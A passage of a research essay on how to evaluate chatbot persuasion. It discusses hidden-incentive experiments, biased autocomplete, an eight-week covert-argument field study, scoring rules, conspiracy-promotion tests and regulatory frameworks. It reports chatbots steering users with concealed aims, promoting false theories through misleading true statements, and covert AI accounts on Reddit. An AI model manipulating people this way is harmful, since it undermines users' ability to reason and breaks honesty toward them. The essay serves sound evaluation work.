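It is also unclear why the prosocial incentives failed. Shen and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since people may already have agreed with the prosocial position. Another possibility is that some prosocial instructions barely call for persuasion, since a chatbot told to present several perspectives, for instance, isn't arguing for any of them. So the result doesn't show that people are easier to persuade of harmful things than of good ones.

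All the incentives were hidden, but the chatbot could pursue them openly or indirectly. Shen and colleagues illustrate a harmful incentive with a chatbot that tells a lonely user, "I can be the one place you come to", which is an open invitation with a concealed motive. The 10-point shifts are therefore evidence of what a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim can do when it can use any mix of open and indirect techniques.

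The researchers also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. According to the paper's abstract, the models underestimated belief change, but only GPT-4o did so both with and without personal information about the participant. It predicted average changes of 2.0 and 1.7 points, while the actual average was 3.3. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated the change, predicting between 4.8 and 6.1 points. DeepSeek-V3.1's average prediction was almost exactly right without personal information and too low with it.

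Even DeepSeek's predictions for individuals were off by about 15 points on average. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a tester would have to show that before replacing real ratings with predictions. Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text, but none correlated well with how far people's beliefs moved.

### Biased writing assistants

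*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a social issue while an AI writing assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that favored one side. Their writing moved toward the assistant's position, and so did the attitudes they reported in a survey afterward.

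Participants generally didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed, according to Scientific American. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't help.

Warnings about persuasive chatbots have worked considerably better. One possible reason is that readers can weigh an argument that belongs to someone else, but may regard a suggested sentence as their own once they accept it. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports a similar explanation from the researchers, who think people change their attitudes because they effectively write the biased views themselves. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did.

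This need not contradict O'Keefe's finding that stated conclusions persuade more, because someone who accepts the suggestion "The city should introduce the charge because" sees the conclusion stated in their own essay. They have also helped express the view without having to work it out. If helping to express a view is what persuades people, a chatbot could get a similar effect by asking users to explain why someone might support the charge.

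The experiments also show a gap in the definitions. A suggested sentence can state the target claim openly, so it isn't indirect suggestion, but it also differs from ordinary affirmation because the model presents the claim as the user's words. A tester of writing assistants should save both the suggestions and the text that participants accepted, and count the claims in each separately. A tester who counts only what the assistant says in its own voice could have nothing to score.

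### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure that participants spent time on it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot as they normally would. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- The hidden-argument group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
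- The control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The open-conversation group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for each effect would be about 0.09 standard deviations, or less if the analysis adjusted for starting attitudes. The hidden arguments may therefore have had no effect, and any effect they had was very unlikely to be close to that of the open conversation.

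Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right for people who seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. It is less reassuring about people who raise the topic themselves, such as those who have used AI for election information. Estimates of their share of American adults range from 8% to 40%, according to CITP Blog.

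The hidden-argument and open-conversation groups differed in at least three ways, so the result does not show that open persuasion is ten times as strong as suggestion.

Only one of the two chatbots hid its aim, but this probably can't explain the gap in persuasion, because hiding the aim usually makes the same arguments more persuasive. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot identical and varied only what people knew about it, disclosing its aim roughly halved the attitude shift. Instructing a model to conceal its aim can still weaken persuasion by making the model hold back. This may have happened in Salvi and colleagues' study of shopping chatbots, where sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7% with such an instruction.

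The open conversation was entirely about the policy, whereas a hidden argument might be one remark in a long answer about mortgage rates. Persuasion depends heavily on how many facts a chatbot presents, so a few scattered remarks could easily have less effect than ten minutes of concentrated argument.

**Natural exposure.** Everyone in the open-conversation group discussed the policy, but people in the hidden-argument group encountered the arguments only if the topic came up. Suppose it came up for one user in ten and the modified chatbot had no effect on the rest. The effect among the users who did encounter the arguments would then be

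**0.034 / 0.10 = 0.34 standard deviations,**

almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. If the topic came up for everyone, the effect would be just 0.034. The overall result is the same in both cases, but the first would mean that hidden arguments work well and seldom get the chance, and the second that they hardly work at all.

Timing may also contribute to the gap, because the open conversation came at the end of the study, while some of the hidden arguments could have been weeks old when participants gave their final opinions. But fading alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15, which is still roughly four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

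A chatbot can also argue explicitly while concealing why it is arguing, so concealment is different from implication. Kalla's chatbot argued against the user's view, which can be done in this way. The AI accounts that researchers secretly ran on Reddit hid from readers that they were AI and why they were there, but they argued openly. *How Far Did They Go?* found disagreement, correction or a challenge to the other person's premises in 93.3% of the 1,532 comments, and about three-quarters cited outside sources.

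Running the traffic experiment with and without disclosing the chatbot's intent would separate the effect of implication from that of concealment, because all participants discuss the same policy for the same number of exchanges. Measuring the effect of exposure requires another experiment, in which the chatbot always hides its aim and the tester varies how often the topic comes up, for example by giving participants either one or three related tasks a week.

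The simplest way to use the conversation logs from a field experiment like Kalla's is to find everyone who raised the topic, in both the hidden-argument group and the control group, and compare how attitudes changed between the two groups. This keeps the benefit of random assignment as long as the two chatbots behave identically until the user first raises the topic. Comparing users who raised it often with those who raised it once would be unfair, since a user may keep returning to the topic because the chatbot keeps disagreeing with them.

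## Which technique an evaluation should count

A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot may want a single number for how much its persuasion matters. A tester could calculate one from three measures in the traffic experiment: how far each technique moved beliefs, how many people noticed, and how much of the effect remains when people know the chatbot's aim. There are several reasonable ways to combine these, and the choice affects which technique looks worse.

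### Four scoring rules

The simplest rule counts the persuasive effect alone, which is 4.0 points for repeated affirmation and 3.0 for indirect suggestion.

A tester who thinks people can defend themselves against steering they notice might multiply each technique's effect by the share of people who didn't notice it. After correction for guessing, that share was about 44% in the affirmation group and 89% in the suggestion group.

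Another rule is to estimate how much a model moves beliefs when nobody tells it which technique to use. Suppose the model then repeatedly affirms a position in 2% of its conversations about the charge and indirectly suggests a position in 30%. The tester multiplies each technique's effect by how often the model uses that technique.

Under the last rule, the evaluator repeats the experiment with the intent to persuade disclosed and counts only the part of the effect that disappears. If disclosure cuts the effect of affirmation from 4.0 to 3.0 points and the effect of suggestion from 3.0 to 1.0, the evaluator counts 1.0 point for affirmation and 2.0 for suggestion.

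| Rule | Repeated affirmation | Indirect suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change alone | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Belief change × share who didn't notice | 4.0 × 0.44 ≈ 1.8 | 3.0 × 0.89 ≈ 2.7 |
| Belief change × unprompted propensity | 4.0 × 0.02 = 0.08 | 3.0 × 0.30 = 0.90 |
| Belief change lost under disclosure | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 |

Affirmation ranks first under one rule and suggestion under the other three. That count isn't a reason to favor suggestion, because the figures are invented and different ones would give a different order. For example, if only a third of people had noticed the affirmation, the techniques would tie at 2.7 in the second row.

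The rankings are also less certain than they look in the table. With 400 people per group, the gap of 0.9 points in the second row has a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 3.0. The gap of 1.0 in the last row has a wider one, from about −2.9 to 4.9, because it depends on four groups instead of three and gives each one full weight. A tester would need about 12,600 people in each of those four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gap under the disclosure rule.

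### What the rules assume

If noticing protects people, the noticing rule counts that protection twice. The protection would already have lowered the 4.0-point average for affirmation, and multiplying that average by 0.44 discounts for it again.

In the earlier example, the 240 people who reported steering moved 2 points on average, and the 160 who didn't moved 9.5. Subtracting the neutral group's 1.0 point leaves an effect of 8.5 points among the 160. They are 40% of the group, so they contribute 0.40 × 8.5 = 3.4 points to the average effect. Suggestion has a total effect of 3.0 points, so affirmation would probably rank first again. This calculation is shaky because people who notice steering may differ from people who don't in how far they would have moved anyway.

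If noticing an attempt to persuade them doesn't protect people, the multiplication is arithmetically correct, but the main reason for discounting noticed influence is gone. Someone could still defend the discount on principle, by arguing that people who notice the attempt and keep listening have accepted it.

What people notice also matters. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's starting view, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, which would make arguing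 with it pointless. A tester who counted "I could tell it was an AI" as noticing would therefore be crediting something that may make people easier to persuade.

The propensity rule suits ordinary use but not misuse. A campaign group that runs its own chatbot can tell it which technique to use, so the 2% and 30% figures no longer matter. The relevant measures are then whether the model follows the instruction and how far it moves beliefs.

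Multiplying also gives a zero to any technique with no measured effect, however often the model uses it. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, argues that attempts which seem to fail can still create doubt or influence vulnerable people who weren't in the test. For a topic such as terrorist recruitment, where even a tiny success rate would be serious, the number of attempts deserves its own score.

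The disclosure rule rests on the assumption that a notice only removes concealment, which an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives reason to doubt. Their chatbot argued openly, with facts, and disclosing its aim still removed about half of the attitude shift. Under the rule, that half would count as hidden influence. Some of it may have been, if people mistook an advocate for a neutral adviser. But the notice may also have made people resist good arguments along with bad ones.

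The open-argument condition can serve as a rough check. If disclosure also takes 1 point off the effect of open argument with evidence, a tester could treat that point as resistance to the notice itself. Subtracting it leaves 0 for affirmation and 1 for suggestion. This assumes that the notice reduces every technique's effect by the same number of points, which may well be false.

Disclosure can also leave hidden influence in place. Warnings made no difference to people using the biased writing assistants, so the rule would score that influence at about zero, though it is among the best published examples of hidden influence. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, many shoppers apparently didn't take in the labels. A disclosure score therefore depends on the quality of the notice as well as the technique, and is most useful for deciding whether to require that particular notice.

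### Arguments about what should count

One reason to count every belief change is that the consequences don't depend on the technique. Someone who buys supplement A and drives to work groggy runs the same risk whether the chatbot recommended A six times or only described it warmly. Counting every change also means a developer can't lower the score by replacing one technique with another that works equally well.

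A test that counts all persuasion also counts good teaching. The best-supported explanation of why chatbots persuade people is that they present facts, so a model that explains evidence well could look more dangerous than one that manipulates badly. Using only false or harmful targets avoids this problem for a supplement with side effects, but not for a traffic charge, because residents disagree about whether supporting it would be a bad outcome.

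Others would count only influence that bypasses reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to deliberate, from *outcome harm*, which occurs if the person's beliefs or behavior change in ways that harm their interests. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, so a clumsy manipulator does something wrong even if no one's mind changes. Their account also explains why a good teacher who changes many minds isn't a threat.

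Manipulation is difficult to measure because a rating that rises from 40 to 45 doesn't show whether the person changed their mind by reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because both manipulation and ordinary persuasion could have contributed to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also covers kinds of persuasion that some might regard as neutral or beneficial, because manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

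This position may also count against repeated affirmation, the openly stated technique, more than the position's supporters expect. The first statement that the city should introduce the charge is testimony, but the next five add no reason to introduce it. If a single statement has an effect of 2.5 points, the remaining 1.5 points of affirmation's effect probably come from familiarity or pressure, and would count as bypassing reasoning. A leading question, however, can make someone think seriously about how they would use the time they save.

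A third position is that an evaluation should count only techniques users can't see. Smith and colleagues hold that the most dangerous manipulation works without people fully realizing how or why their judgment is changing. Users can resist pressure they see, and journalists and regulators can see it too, but none of them can correct influence that stays hidden.

But a score based only on hiddenness would give zero to a chatbot that openly tells damaging lies or wears people down by nagging. The score would also depend on the audience, since a suspicious user may see through a reply that a tired user would not. Shen and colleagues instead identify manipulation by both its hidden intent and its mechanism, such as emotional or social pressure, and then separately assess whether it serves the user or some competing interest. They note that steering a person away from a considered choice may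 benefit society and still be paternalistic toward that person. For example, a chatbot might quietly build support for a traffic charge that cleans the city's air.

Finally, a tester can report each technique separately, without combining the results into a total score. A total requires a judgment that experiments can't supply about how much worse unnoticed influence is than influence people notice. If the report gives each technique's effect, how often people notice it, the model's propensity to use it, and its effect when disclosed, readers can apply their own weights.

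The strongest objection is that a release decision has to be yes or no, and a developer with eight numbers can draw attention to the two best. The remedy is to set limits before the test, for example by holding back the model if either technique moves beliefs by more than 5 points or if suggestion appears in more than 10% of unprompted conversations. Those limits still contain value judgments, but anyone can see and dispute them.

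Separate figures seem best for a general test of persuasion, but a single rule makes more sense when the decision is narrow. Measuring belief change suits questions about misuse of a compliant model, while questions about everyday advice require measuring propensity.

### Accurate and false persuasion

None of the four rules depends on whether the chatbot is right. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasion toward and away from falsehood in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

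The table shows the average change toward the side the model had instructions to take.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

These are changes from the starting rating, not persuasive effects as defined earlier, because the researchers had no control group. They relied instead on earlier studies in which beliefs hardly changed after an unrelated chat.

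In the first two rows, the difference between promoting and debunking isn't statistically significant. A rule based on belief change alone would therefore score a chatbot that spreads conspiracy theories about the same as one that corrects them. For claims with a right answer, the tester can instead count movement toward the truth as positive and movement away from it as negative, which turns the first row into −13.6 and +12.1. This works for "The charge would cut traffic" but not for "The city should introduce the charge", which has no right answer.

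Checking the chatbot's individual claims isn't enough. Instructing the model to argue accurately reduced the share of clearly false claims in conspiracy-promoting chats from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average belief change fell by about three-fifths. Part of that fall came from the 14.8% of chats in which the model no longer promoted the theory, where belief in it dropped by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's.

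Costello and colleagues think the remaining effect came largely from *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they imply something false. These are methods of indirect suggestion, although here the model also stated the conclusion openly. Even among the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations in each of the first three experiments, belief rose by 5 to 12 points. That comparison is only suggestive because the researchers didn't assign conversations to be accurate or inaccurate, but it is still a good reason to test people's beliefs afterward with several factual questions, as well as to check what the chatbot told them.

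People who care about process harm would object to excluding accurate persuasion entirely, since a hidden push toward the truth still gives the person no chance to weigh it. A model that can correct false beliefs might also be able to create them. The experiments support that concern for most of the models, but not for GPT-5.2. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Testers can't infer how well a model will promote falsehoods from how well it corrects them, so they should test both.

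Evaluators won't be able to tell the difference from users' opinions of the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants rated the promoting and debunking models as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a model argued for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points after a model argued against it.

The experiments also found differences that an average belief score misses. In the first, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting group. In the fourth, debunking reduced the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by only about 4 to 9 points with three of the models and lowered it by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, apparently because people hesitate to repeat in public what a chatbot has only partly convinced them of.

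After the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. That reversibility is a weak reason to count the harm for less, because outside an experiment nobody arranges a correction for a user who doesn't know they need one.

### What laws and developers count

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only when a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. For manipulative techniques, the practice must also materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It is enough for the system to have this effect, so the lack of an instruction to persuade isn't a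 complete defense. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

A four-point rise in support for a traffic charge would fall far short of this standard. No ethical experiment could meet it directly, because researchers can't set out to cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller outcomes for that reason, and because minor harms to many people might add up to a large harm to society.

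The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Its description covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The Code thus gives extra weight to hidden influence, but influence doesn't have to be hidden to count as harmful manipulation.

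Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for model capabilities that could pose severe risks without added safeguards. One threshold covers manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. An earlier definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), referred to systematic and substantial changes in beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts. Neither wording distinguishes stated claims from implied ones. Because the threshold concerns misuse, it depends on how well a model persuades when someone tells it to, which is close to counting belief change alone.

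In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) of Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and warns that behavior in the company's experiments doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less severe risks. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI research, and misalignment, but not manipulation.

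OpenAI included persuasion among the tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. A tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company says it handles persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

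Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk category. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that OpenAI is still responsible for its part. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments give some support to OpenAI's position that the harm can be remedied, at least where someone delivers a correction. The existing experiments also suggest that persuasion would qualify as measurable.

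OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It sets no numerical limit on belief change. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) promised a revised Preparedness Framework, but the changes it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security. When OpenAI announced its Astra model on September 1, *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

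Anthropic's January 2026 constitution takes the process view. It tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Its honesty rules cover misleading suggestion. Deliberately repeating a claim to make it feel true would presumably count as exploiting a bias. The constitution guides training and, like the Model Spec, doesn't specify how much manipulation would be too much.

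A tester who wants results that are useful under all these rules needs separate measures of propensity, some indication of harm, and efficacy with and without disclosure, because a combined score would fit none of the rules.

### The dispute over reach

Experiments that assign people to conversations can produce large effects. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on studies in which partisan chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. About one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they will.

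Participants in those studies had agreed to talk with a chatbot, so the results don't measure how often people would choose to. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, a saving of about a quarter to a half.

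Kalla's eight-week experiment supports this view, since hidden arguments in everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of one assigned conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also sees little evidence that anyone is using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, but warns that this could change. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a well-run hidden campaign would leave little for outsiders to find.

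*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about future systems, argues that an AI with many points of contact could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, but is unlikely to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Nobody has tested such systems in this role, but the argument is still a reply to Simon on one point, because an assistant that an official consults all day already has the official's attention.

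Indirect suggestion may reach more people than repeated affirmation, because a chatbot can include a slanted description in an answer the user wanted anyway, while open persuasion needs a willing listener. Suppose the traffic chatbot has a million users and 5% of them discuss the charge with it once. At the invented rates of 30% and 2%, about 15,000 people would encounter suggestion and 1,000 would encounter repeated affirmation. Averaged over all users, the effects would be 0.045 points for suggestion and 0.004 for repeated affirmation. These sound negligible, but the 15,000 people who encountered suggestion would still have moved by 3 points on average.

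The 5% has to come from usage records rather than a persuasion experiment, and it will vary widely between products and topics. Testers should therefore publish the effect per conversation and give any estimate of reach separately. For an assistant that advises officials, an average over the whole public would be the wrong measure. Testers would need participants who make decisions like those officials make, and who use the assistant for weeks.
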